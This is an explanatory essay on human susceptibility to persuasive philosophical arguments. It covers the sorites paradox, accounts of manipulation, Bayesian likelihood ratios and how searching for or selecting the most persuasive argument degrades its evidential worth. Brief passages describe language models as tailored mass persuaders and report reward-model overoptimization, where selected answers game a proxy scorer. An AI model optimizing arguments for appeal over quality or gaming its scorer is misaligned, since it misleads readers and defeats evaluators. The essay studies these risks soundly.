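# Human Susceptibility to Persuasive Philosophical Arguments and AI-Driven Manipulation

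## Persuasion, manipulation and why philosophical arguments are hard to check

Philosophical arguments sometimes lead people to accept conclusions that are false, or that they would drop on hearing a good reply. Studying this susceptibility involves both logic and psychology. AI researchers have recently begun studying it too, because language models (AI systems that generate text, such as those behind chatbots) can write persuasive arguments in any quantity and tailor them to the reader. Researchers study what makes a bad argument convincing, how much arguments of any quality change moral and philosophical views in practice, and what defences might help.

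A very old example is the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*. It runs as follows:

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If one grain does not make a heap, neither do two.
3. If two grains do not make a heap, neither do three.
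4. The premises continue in this way, one grain at a time, up to a million.
5. Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

Almost nobody accepts the conclusion that a million grains are not a heap, yet the premises look harmless, since adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. The argument's only rule of inference, which it applies 999,999 times, is about the simplest there is: from "A" and "if A then B", conclude "B". The argument also works backwards. A million grains make a heap, and taking one grain away never destroys a heap, so a single grain is a heap. People reason like this outside philosophy too, for instance when they put off an unwelcome task because one more day never matters.

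Logicians call a deductive argument *valid* when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a *sound* argument as a valid one whose premises are all true. *Persuasiveness* is how far an argument moves its audience. An argument may persuade nearly everybody or nobody, whether or not it is sound. Philosophers who study fallacies mostly think of them as what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* calls "deceptively bad arguments", meaning arguments that persuade better than they should.

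Most theorists think that the heap argument is defective and the defect can be found, but they disagree about what it is. Some hold that "heap" has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover, so one of the premises is false but we can never know which. Supervaluationists hold that a statement about heaps is true only if it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise. Suppose a heap could reasonably begin anywhere between 20 and 200 grains. Each place to draw the line makes exactly one premise false, but a different one each time, so "some premise is false" is true even though no particular premise is false. Both camps call the argument valid but unsound, yet they disagree about whether any particular premise is false. Others deny that logic applies to vague words, or accept the paradox and conclude that such words are incoherent or empty.

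### Why philosophy is a hard case

Listeners can tell that the heap argument is wrong before they find the mistake, because everyone agrees that a million grains make a heap. An agreed answer that people can check a judgement against is called a *ground truth*. Philosophical arguments that change minds seldom have one. People disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, or whether a traveller survives if a machine takes them apart and rebuilds them elsewhere, and there is nowhere to look up the answer.

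Arithmetic is much easier to check than philosophy. A pupil who multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 398 can add up seventeen 24s and learn within a minute that the answer is 408. Weather forecasts take longer to check. A forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain learns little from one day, but over several hundred such forecasts it should rain about 70 times in every hundred. If it rains only 50 times in every hundred, the forecaster knows the forecasts were too high and by how much. Someone who accepts a bad argument about personal identity may believe its conclusion for forty years without meeting any event that bears on it.

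Training does not obviously make up for the lack of feedback. In stockbroking and long-range political forecasting, where feedback is also poor, experts generally do no better than novices. Some philosophers reply that their training protects them from the mistakes undergraduates make in experiments. In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) pointed out that this is a substantive empirical claim and used psychological research on expertise to question it.

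An outsider can't simply ask an expert about a disputed argument either, because the verdict may depend on which expert they choose. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 philosophical questions. The list, PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, offers three rival theories of vagueness, the topic that includes the heap, and asks whether philosophy makes a lot of progress, a little or none.

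Some parts of a philosophical argument are easy to check, which can make the rest look sounder than it is. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will keep any such promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Multiplying this payoff by the probability gives an expected gain of 100 happy days, while the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal admits he can find no mistake in the calculation and hands the wallet over.

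Pascal's multiplication is correct, but the assumptions he granted beforehand need examining: that happiness adds up without limit, that he has no aversion to risk, and that the mugger is equally likely to keep a promise of any size. When the mugger was still offering money, Pascal gave him perhaps one chance in a thousand of repaying ten times the wallet's contents and a far smaller chance of repaying two thousand times. He stopped making that sensible adjustment once the mugger offered days of life instead. A reader can check the multiplication in seconds but cannot look up whether value has an upper bound.

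### Persuasion, deference and manipulation

*Persuading* someone means changing their belief by giving them reasons or information they can inspect and reject. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in much the same way, but adds that people often conflate the two.

*Deference* is believing something because a source says so. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, give the example of a physicist who teaches that matter has more than four phases. Her listeners haven't checked this; they believe her because she seems to know. In the paper's contrasting example, a friend advises someone who rides five flat, paved miles to work against buying a downhill mountain bike. The buyer can see for herself that the bike would be slow and uncomfortable, so the friend needs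 no authority on the subject. Deference and reasons often mix, as when the buyer is persuaded partly by the reasons and partly by her trust in the friend.

It is sensible to defer to a physicist about physics, but many philosophers think deference is out of place in ethics. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or a professor says so seems to have no moral understanding of her own. The lack of ground truth in ethics adds a practical difficulty. A physicist's reputation rests on experiments that other physicists can repeat, while a moral adviser, human or machine, has no comparable record of having been right.

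*Manipulation* is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups. One treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which fits nagging and emotional blackmail better than it fits arguments. The other two apply directly to arguments, but they conflict with each other.

On the bypassing account, a manipulator gets around the target's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as people imagine. Taken literally, this account excludes nearly everything people ordinarily call manipulation, because a guilt trip or a flattering exaggeration still gives the target something to think about. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.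 This definition fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90 per cent survival rate rather than a 10 per cent death rate, and few of them notice why. But the definition has trouble including peer pressure, which is usually obvious to the target. Widening the account again to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad, because it then counts dressing well for a job interview as manipulation.

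The rival account is based on the quality of the reasons. According to the philosopher Claudia Mills, a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". The manipulator chooses reasons for their effect on the listener and does not care whether they justify anything.

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a case that the two accounts classify differently. Jones is running for president of the United States and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He quotes Scripture in support of his platform, although he is very sceptical about both God and Scripture. His listeners infer that he is like them and that this gives them a reason to vote for him. Jones's plan depends on their reasoning rather than bypassing it, so he does not manipulate them on the literal bypassing account. On Mills's account he does, because he presents as good a reason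 that he thinks is worthless. Gorin counts the case against the bypassing view because he finds it plausible that Jones manipulates the voters. A defender of the hidden-influence version could reply that Jones hides his disbelief.

Gorin then describes a case of influence through philosophical argument. Jacques believes that only God gives life meaning, and that a life without meaning is not worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, collects the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques considers them calmly, accepts them and kills himself. James could have done this without using any argument he thought was faulty, and he didn't have to argue for the step from atheism to suicide, because Jacques already believed it. Gorin says that to cover this case, Mills would have to add that a manipulator may also exploit mistakes the target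 is already making.

Gorin finds even the amended account inadequate. He imagines a speaker who plans to tell an enormous lie in two months and builds trust until then with sensible advice, true statements and sound arguments. The speaker then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin holds that this was manipulation throughout. The intuition is weaker here, since the listener gained only true beliefs and good advice. The case of Jacques is harder to dismiss, and it is enough to show that one cannot always tell from the text of an argument whether someone is using it to manipulate, and may have to know why the speaker chose it.

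That creates a difficulty with software, which may have no motives in the ordinary sense. An algorithm can test many versions of a message and keep those that change behaviour most, and the messages it keeps may be ones we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Mills's definition does not cover this case, because nobody involved needs to know that the reasons are bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates, or use "manipulation" in a looser sense. Michael Klenk instead proposes defining manipulation as influencing someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them. This definition has the advantage of applying to a salesman and a selection algorithm in the same terms.

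There is no generally agreed definition of manipulation, and Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will ever define it. For most purposes, it is enough to say broadly that manipulation changes someone's belief or choice by means that bypass or exploit their reasoning. The word "exploit" is needed to cover people like Jones and James.

### When a change of mind is a mistake

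Whether a speaker manipulates is a separate question from whether the listener makes a mistake. Jones's voters may have picked the better candidate despite being manipulated, and an honest teacher can pass on a bad argument. When nobody can verify the conclusion, a critic cannot show that the listener is wrong by pointing to the right answer, but can still show that a premise is false, that a step is invalid, or that the listener would return to their earlier view after hearing the other side.

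Premises about ordinary facts are the easiest to test. An argument against eating some animal may rest on a claim about its nervous system, which biologists can investigate even if nobody can test whether eating it is wrong. Writing an argument out in full exposes its invalid steps. But an argument with a false premise or an invalid step can still have a true conclusion. "All mammals are animals, and all whales are animals, so all whales are mammals" is invalid, although whales are mammals. Someone persuaded by this argument would hold a true belief for a bad reason.

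The remaining test is whether a person keeps a new belief after hearing the best reply to the argument for it. Suppose a student accepts an argument that nobody is ever responsible for anything, then hears the best reply and returns to her earlier view. Her return is some evidence that the first change was a mistake. It is not proof, because the reply may be more persuasive despite being the worse argument, or she may favour whatever she heard last. A fair trial would use advocates of similar skill on both sides and vary the order in which they speak. An advantage of this test is that an experimenter can run it without knowing which side is right. It could be tried on Bostrom's Pascal, with a friend reminding him how he treated large promises five minutes earlier and seeing whether he still wanted to hand over his wallet.

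### Measuring how far people move

Experiments on persuasion report an *effect size*, a measure of how far people moved, and the choice of unit can make the same change look large or small. Suppose five people rate the claim "eating meat is wrong" from 0 to 100 and give it 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80. The average is 50. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from that average, which here is 20. All five then read an argument, and each raises their rating by 10 points, or half a standard deviation. The share who rate the claim above 50 rises from two in five to three in five, an increase of 20 percentage points.

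Suppose a second group starts much closer together, at 44, 48, 50, 52 and 56, and everyone in it also moves up by 10.

| | Shift on the scale | Standard deviation before | Shift in standard deviations | Share above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spread group | 10 points | 20 | 0.5 | 40% to 60% |
| Closely grouped | 10 points | 4 | 2.5 | 40% to 100% |

Reporting effects in standard deviations lets readers compare studies that used different scales, but the result depends on how much people disagreed to begin with. If effects are reported in percentage points of agreement, the result depends on how many people started just below the cutoff for agreement.

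Real experiments also need a control group that does not receive the persuasive message, so that researchers can subtract the change that would have happened anyway. Simon cites an experiment on political conversations with chatbots, with more than 42,000 participants, in which the average shift relative to the control group was around 10 points out of 100. That average could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

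## When a convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion

Suppose a reader finishes an argument for a surprising claim, finds it convincing and cannot see anything wrong with it. How much more confident should she be that the claim is true? Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, answers in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(seems convincing | true) / P(seems convincing | false)

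The prior odds are the odds she gave the claim before reading the argument, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterwards. The fraction, called the *likelihood ratio*, is the probability that such an argument would convince her if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would convince her if the claim were false.

Suppose she initially thought the claim was 5 per cent likely, which is odds of 1 to 19, and arguments of this kind are five times as likely to convince her when the conclusion is true as when it is false. The odds become 5 to 19, or about 21 per cent. Her confidence has roughly quadrupled, but she should still think the claim is probably false. If arguments for false claims convince her just as often as arguments for true ones, the ratio is 1 instead of 5, and she should stay at 5 per cent however compelling she finds the reasoning.

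Suppose a reader sees one argument for each of 1,000 claims, 50 of which are true. She finds half the arguments for true claims convincing, and a tenth of those for false claims. She is then convinced of 25 true claims and 95 false ones, so a convincing argument should raise her confidence in a claim from 5 per cent to about 21 per cent (25 out of 120). The arguments that don't convince her are for 25 true claims and 855 false ones, so an unconvincing argument should lower her confidence to about 3 per cent.

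The rule assumes that the claim is either true or false, and some philosophers deny that moral claims are either. They could still use the rule by replacing "true" with "would survive the best replies".

### Alexander's case for ignoring arguments

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes his own experience as a reader whose ratio is about 1. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory about the ancient world, and thought it so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. When he did read them, he couldn't believe he had been so dumb. Then he read the replies to the rebuttals and felt silly for ever having doubted Velikovsky. He went back and forth like this several more times.

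Alexander escaped by reading other crackpots. Some were almost as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them had seemingly overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He did not want to spend thirty years learning enough to judge for himself, so he decided to believe the professors. If someone now gives him a good argument that historians have the Early Bronze Age all wrong, he will agree that it makes complete sense but refuse to change his mind.

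Alexander calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness, and "the correct Bayesian action". He reasons that if false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, an argument's convincingness is no evidence for its conclusion, and he should keep his prior. He trusts his own reasoning in most cases and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks most people should apply it far more widely than he does, because almost any articulate person could otherwise talk them into anything.

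Some of Alexander's examples come from philosophy. He says he has never heard a coherent argument against Pascal's mugging or Bostrom's argument about whether we live in a computer simulation, and has never met anyone who fully accepts either and lives accordingly. But one can coherently reject Pascal's mugging by denying its assumption that value adds up without limit. Many people who couldn't name that assumption would still refuse to give the mugger their wallets, and Alexander thinks they are right to refuse.

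### Does the calculation support him?

A ratio of 1 should leave a person's confidence unchanged. In *Epistemic learned helplessness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong of the essay of the same name, the commenter TimS objected that this only restates the person's ignorance of the topic, and that someone who knows too little to evaluate the arguments should learn how. TimS is right that Bayes' theorem cannot show that anybody's ratio is 1, so Alexander needs separate evidence for that.

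At most one of several incompatible alternative histories can be true, so if nearly all of them convince Alexander, he must find most false ones convincing. Suppose false theories convince him 80 per cent of the time. Even if true theories always convinced him, they would do so only 1.25 times as often as false ones, so being convinced should raise a prior of 5 per cent to about 6 per cent at most. This is good evidence about how Alexander judges popular books of alternative history. It is much weaker evidence about how he would judge a technical paper by an archaeologist, and weaker still for an argument in ethics.

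Alexander also claims more than the calculation supports. He says he will not "admit even the slightest possibility" that the other person is right, but if he thought a claim 5 per cent likely before the conversation, he should still think it 5 per cent likely afterwards. And if his sense that an argument is convincing is worthless in some field, so is his sense that an argument there is silly. He cannot ignore the arguments that impress him and still count the weak ones against their conclusions. Deferring to the professors avoids this problem because it relies on neither reaction.

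Other readers on the LessWrong thread looked at which arguments people hear. A commenter called satt believes in plate tectonics without having looked up the evidence. Someone who thinks the Earth is shrinking has probably looked it up in order to attack it, so satt would expect to lose a debate with them despite being right. Another commenter added that fringe theories with weak arguments seldom attract sensible defenders, so the ones we hear about tend to sound good. Both effects raise the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing a convincing argument if its conclusion is false. A persuader who tries many arguments and keeps the most successful can raise it further.

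A third commenter distinguished understanding an argument from being unable to counter it, and warned that people who accept whatever they cannot counter are open to all kinds of manipulation. The distinction is useful but hard to apply to oneself, because people can mistakenly think they understand an argument, as Alexander did with Velikovsky's.

### Moore's reply

Besides her prior and her reaction to the argument as a whole, the listener can weigh the premises against her confidence that the conclusion is false. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore did this in the early twentieth century, in reply to philosophers who denied that we know of any material objects. He told his audience that this was a finger and that they all knew it, then challenged any philosopher to argue against that without relying at some point on a far less certain premise. Someone who is surer that the conclusion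 is false than that the premises are all true can reasonably reject a premise, even before finding out what is wrong with it. Most people treat the heap argument this way.

Someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument but denies its conclusion must either reject a premise or accept the conclusion, and the argument's validity doesn't determine which. In his reply, Moore gives up whichever belief he was least sure of.

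Two listeners hear a valid argument with two premises, each of which seems 90 per cent likely on its own. One listener initially gives the conclusion a 1 per cent chance and the other gives it 30 per cent. If each listener treated the three statements as independent until they noticed that the premises entail the conclusion, they must now rule out the combination in which both premises are true and the conclusion is false, then scale up the probabilities of the remaining combinations so that they add to 100 per cent.

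| | Each premise, before | Each premise, after | Conclusion, before | Conclusion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm opponent | 90% | 50% | 1% | 5% |
| Mild opponent | 90% | 77% | 30% | 69% |

The firm opponent ends up doubting the premises, as Moore did, and the mild opponent accepts the conclusion. Both have reasoned correctly from their initial beliefs. Moore's reply is therefore only as justified as the listener's initial confidence that the conclusion is false. Hardly anyone would question Moore's confidence about a finger, but confidence that eating meat is acceptable is much more open to question.

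Jeremy Fantl extends the reply to contested subjects in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He argues that a person can still know something after spending considerable time with a counterargument, finding it compelling and failing to find a flaw in it. Someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy also knows that any argument that he didn't is misleading, and in standard situations she should not let a misleading argument change her confidence. Fantl thinks this can apply to amateurs as well as experts. An amateur should expect to miss the flaw in a technical argument, so her failure to find one is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, though learning that experts had also failed might be stronger evidence.

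But people who only think they know something will follow the same advice. Fantl accepts that his principle can't fully guide people until they can tell whether they have knowledge, and he leaves the question of how to tell to the rest of epistemology.

Other philosophers doubt that common sense deserves the priority Moore gave it. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* argues against the idea that common-sense propositions are more plausible than philosophical claims. It also argues against a view Thomas Kelly defended in 2005, that when a judgement about a particular case conflicts with a general principle, one should keep the judgement and drop the principle. Kelly's rule works well for judgements such as "I have fingers", but in ethics many judgements about particular cases have been terrible, and people have sometimes corrected them by appealing to a principle.

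### Doubt in long arguments

An argument can also be weak without having any weak premise. If ten premises are independent and each is 90 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35 per cent. A reader who accepts each premise because it is probably true may not notice that at least one of them is probably false. The heap argument has 999,999 if-then premises. Even if each were 99.9999 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that they were all true would be only about 37 per cent.

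The 35 per cent figure is the probability that all ten premises are true. The conclusion may still be true if at least one of them is false. If it has a 20 per cent chance of being true in that case, its overall probability is about 48 per cent. So a low probability that all the premises are true means that this argument does not establish its conclusion, though something else might.

The probability that all ten premises are true also depends on whether they are independent. It could be as high as 90 per cent if they all rest on the same theory and so are either all true or all false, but it is zero if exactly one of them must be false. Those who think that "heap" has a sharp boundary see the heap argument as an example of the second case, since each premise is almost certainly true but they cannot all be true. A reader can avoid assuming independence by asking how likely each premise is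 *given* that the earlier ones are true, and multiplying those probabilities.

The number of premises in an argument also depends on how the reasoning is divided. An author could state the same reasoning in three premises, each 70 per cent probable, and the product would be about 34 per cent. Critics can make almost any position look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, so they should also split the opposing position, which usually has unstated premises. Extra premises weaken an argument in this way only if it needs all of them. Ten separate arguments for one conclusion, each of which could succeed alone, normally make it more probable.

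### The cost of never giving in

A policy of resisting arguments protects whatever a person already believes. Alexander notes that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird to people who grew up in certain circles, and they will resist it just as he resists Velikovsky's arguments.

Giving arguments no weight can be a serious mistake on moral questions. A woman in a slave-owning society who gives a 5 per cent probability to the claim that slavery is wrong will stay at 5 per cent for life if she treats every argument as having a likelihood ratio of 1. With a ratio of 5, one good argument would take her to 21 per cent and a second, independent one to 57 per cent. Moore's reply would not help her either, because she and her neighbours are quite sure that slavery is acceptable, and any abolitionist argument will have some premise they are less sure of.

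She might answer that she does follow arguments, and that these ones are bad. In a paper summarised in his *Online Papers*, Kelly suggests that the ideal of following the argument where it leads involves "a kind of modalized reasonableness". Roughly, it matters how someone would have responded in other circumstances as well as how they responded in these. If no argument against slavery, however good, would have moved the woman, she isn't following arguments, even when she happens to reject a bad one.

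Arguments can also spread a moral error. A law student researching the history of eugenics commented under the Slate Star Codex essay that nearly everyone involved had "VERY convincing arguments", both legal and scientific, for compulsory sterilisation. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the United States Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law with a single dissent, from Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic whom the student considered wrong about everything else. The student suggests that Butler may have been lucky. He gave no reasons for his dissent, so we do not know whether he had seen a flaw in the arguments or simply refused to change his mind. Ignoring clever arguments would have kept a person out of eugenics when it was new, but it would also have made eugenics harder to remove once it had become respectable opinion.

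Alexander concedes much of this. He writes that people who never develop epistemic learned helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He is glad that they exist and that most people are not like them. That could be a sensible division of labour, provided the majority eventually listens to the minority. He says 99 per cent of people should not take ideas seriously 99 per cent of the time, but offers no measurement to support these figures.

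### Estimating one's own reliability

To use the rule, a reader needs a rough estimate of her own likelihood ratio. One of the LessWrong commenters recommended predicting something hidden and then checking. A reader could take forty settled disputes in a field she does not know, read one side's case in each, write down whether it convinced her, and then look up which side was right. Suppose she read the right side in twenty disputes and was convinced in sixteen, and read the wrong side in the other twenty and was convinced in eight. Her likelihood ratio is then 2, and a convincing argument in that field should raise her confidence in its conclusion from 5 per cent to just under 10.

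Most philosophical questions have no answer that a reader can look up. She could still test herself on some of the skills needed to judge an argument, such as finding an invalid step that somebody has planted in it, and experiments on how people judge bad reasons give some idea of how others do. Passing such a test would not show that she can recognise a false premise about the nature of value.

In a later post on his second blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests practising on conspiracy theories that one does not believe. He recommends reading the believers' own case for them, to learn what false arguments look like, and asking which habits of mind would have kept the believers from being fooled. He advises anyone tempted by such a theory to keep in mind both how strong the evidence feels and how the theory looks to an outsider, as one of a familiar type. They need not resolve the conflict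 at once. Alexander says he treated his own worries about Atlantis this way until he eventually settled them.

In the same post, Alexander advises readers to trust experts over their own judgement, as a first approximation. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written to him that he gets emails every day from cranks, some of whom would be better off never trying to think for themselves again. Alexander agrees that reasoning is extremely hard, but he thinks people can easily exploit a rule of trusting experts. He cites a *New York Times* article which reported that only 36 per cent of economists supported school vouchers and implied that most were against. In the underlying survey, only 19 per cent were against, and the rest were unsure or had not answered. In philosophy, even an accurate survey may show no majority view for the reader to trust.

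Alexander's accidental test with the crackpots requires neither experts nor known answers. A reader can take four theories that exclude one another, read the best case for each and count how many convince her at the time. If three do, at least two of those are false, and at least two thirds of the false theories in the set have convinced her. On that topic, true theories would then be at most 1.5 times as likely to convince her as false ones, so a convincing argument should raise her confidence in a theory from 5 per cent to no more than about 7. Four theories are a very small sample, so she would want to repeat the test on other questions in the same field before relying on the result.

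## What changes when someone searches for the argument that works

A reader who has estimated her own likelihood ratio still has to ask how a particular argument reached her. In *The Bottom Line*, the AI researcher and essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Many imperfect signs indicate which box it is. For instance, boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones. A "clever arguer" offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B bids more. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out the rest. His conclusion depends on who paid him, so it is evidence about the diamond only if the bids are. The signs he lists are real evidence, but the buyer has to allow for the ones he left out.

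Yudkowsky gives a simpler case in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. A coin is equally likely to favour heads by two to one or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If he chose those three flips before looking, the probability that the coin favours heads is 89 per cent. If he would have reported three heads whenever at least three came up, the probability is 59 per cent. If he reported every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6 per cent. The report is the same and true in all three cases, but what the listener should conclude depends on how the speaker chose what to report.

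### Searching until something works

A persuader who has already chosen his conclusion can keep trying arguments until one works. Suppose he tests them on people who react just as his listener would, and shows her only one that convinced them. Suppose also that each argument independently has a 5 per cent chance of convincing them if the conclusion is true and a 1 per cent chance if it is false. The chance that at least one of *n* arguments works is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ if the conclusion is true and 1 − 0.99ⁿ if it is false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio for his finding a convincing argument. This ratio replaces the ratio for a single argument in Bayes' theorem.

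| Arguments tried | Finds one if true | Finds one if false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's confidence, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5 | 21% |
| 50 | 92% | 40% | 2.3 | 11% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 1.007 | 5% |

After 500 attempts, the persuader has almost always found a convincing argument, whether or not he is right, so his success should leave the listener's confidence in his claim at about the 5 per cent she started with. If she learned that he had tried 50 arguments and none had worked, her confidence should fall to about 0.7 per cent, but he has no reason to tell her.

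The listener will seldom know how many arguments the speaker tried. If she thinks there is a nine in ten chance that he tried one and a one in ten chance that he tried 500, the ratio is about 1.3, much closer to the heavy searcher's ratio than to the 5 for someone who tried one argument. Heavy searchers nearly always find a convincing argument and other people rarely do, so a convincing argument probably came from a heavy searcher. This puts an honest speaker who has thought of one good argument at a disadvantage, because his listener cannot tell that he didn't search.

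The model is too pessimistic in assuming that enough searching will produce a convincing argument for anything. If the listener would stay unconvinced of one false claim in three whatever the argument, the ratio can never fall below 1.5. The model also assumes that the attempts are independent, but fifty arguments that share a premise may all fail for the same reason.

Readers who discussed *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* on LessWrong suggested paying attention to how many good points an arguer can make. A listener's confidence should rise while he keeps making them and drop when he runs out, and a weak case from a capable arguer counts against his conclusion. The same holds in the search model, where a persuader who tries 500 arguments should find about 25 convincing ones if his conclusion is true and about 5 if it is false. If he shows the listener all the convincing ones, 13 or more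 count in favour of the conclusion and 12 or fewer count against it.

A persuader can also fake having many convincing arguments. If he secretly tries 2,500 arguments for a false conclusion, he can expect to find 25 that convince. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) describes a similar strategy, in which someone who reports data selectively exaggerates a claim and then supplies roughly the evidence one would expect if the exaggeration were true. Having more data to choose from helps him even if the extra data contain no useful information.

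Yudkowsky warns against using this reasoning to dismiss any opponent as a clever arguer. A listener who knows both sides of a dispute has no reason to think that a hostile speaker is hiding evidence against his position, and should take his facts as they stand. She has more reason for caution if the subject is new to her and she has heard only one side.

### Picking the most persuasive argument

A persuader can also score arguments by persuasiveness and use the one that scores highest. Let an argument's persuasiveness *S* be the sum of its quality *Q*, meaning how well its reasons support the conclusion, and its exploitable appeal *B*, meaning whatever else wins people over, such as a confident tone. Assume *Q* and *B* are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that *Q* has variance 1 and *B* has variance *v*. An argument with score *s* then has an expected quality of *s*/(1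 + *v*).

The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of *S* is √(1 + *v*). If *v* is 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 arguments scores about 4.6, and 2.3 of that is quality. If *v* is 9, it scores about 10.3, but only 1.0 of that is quality. A persuader who could select on quality alone would get an argument with a quality of about 3.2.

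Selection still improves the argument in this model, since one picked at random would have an expected quality of zero, but a better argument doesn't make a false conclusion true. When *v* is 9, further searching adds mostly appeal. Going from a thousand arguments to a million raises expected quality from 1.0 to 1.5 and expected appeal from 9.2 to 13.8.

A listener who treats the score as a measure of quality will overestimate the winning argument, even if scores are accurate on average for unselected arguments. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends the Bayesian remedy of pulling the estimate back towards a typical value, which here means dividing the score by 1 + *v*. She needs some idea of *v* to do this, and a more accurate estimate doesn't make the argument any better.

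The result is worse if quality and appeal are negatively correlated, as they would be if a writer had to drop qualifications to sound confident. When *v* is 9, a correlation below −1/3 makes the highest-scoring arguments worse than average.

Researchers have seen selection backfire in software. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large scoring model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to predict which of two answers it would prefer. They then generated up to 60,000 answers to a prompt and kept the one that a small model scored highest. As they selected harder, the large model's score for the chosen answer first rose and then fell. It roughly followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original ones, and α and β depend on the small model. This formula peaks when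 *d* is α/(2β). Under the normal model above, quality always rises with the score used for selection, so Gao and his co-authors concluded that some other effect must also be involved. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in systems that learn from preferences without a separate scoring model. Gao and his co-authors used general instructions as prompts, so their results don't show whether there would be a peak for persuasive arguments, or where it would be.

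One possible explanation is that extreme appeal is more common than a normal distribution allows. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of personal wealth, a few values are far larger than the rest. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) considered options that score above some threshold. They proved that if the error in the score (here, appeal) is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of these options falls all the way back to the average as the threshold rises. Suppose one argument in the thousand contains a trick that adds 20 points to its score, when *v* is 1 and the best of the others scores about 4.6. That argument wins almost regardless of its quality, so its expected quality is about the same as that of an argument picked at random.

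Kwa and colleagues also proved that with a light-tailed error, expected quality rises without limit if quality has no upper bound. They tested two scoring models for heavy tails and mostly found light ones, although one test was ambiguous. We don't know whether appeal is heavy-tailed or light-tailed when people judge philosophical arguments. If a few lines of argument are extraordinarily persuasive for reasons unrelated to their merits, a long search will tend to find them.

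### Steering a perfectly rational listener

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a persuader can influence someone who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In the paper's main example, a prosecutor and a judge both think a defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses whom to question and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the results in full.

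Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then 50 per cent likely to be guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 of the 100.

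The judge has reasoned correctly in every case. Her confidence in guilt rises to 50 per cent in 60 cases and falls to zero in the other 40, so it averages 30 per cent, as it did at the start. A rational listener's confidence always averages out to its starting level, and no choice of evidence can raise that average. But the prosecutor can choose evidence that raises her confidence to the level she needs to convict in as many cases as possible. His work doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She gets 70 out of 100 right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

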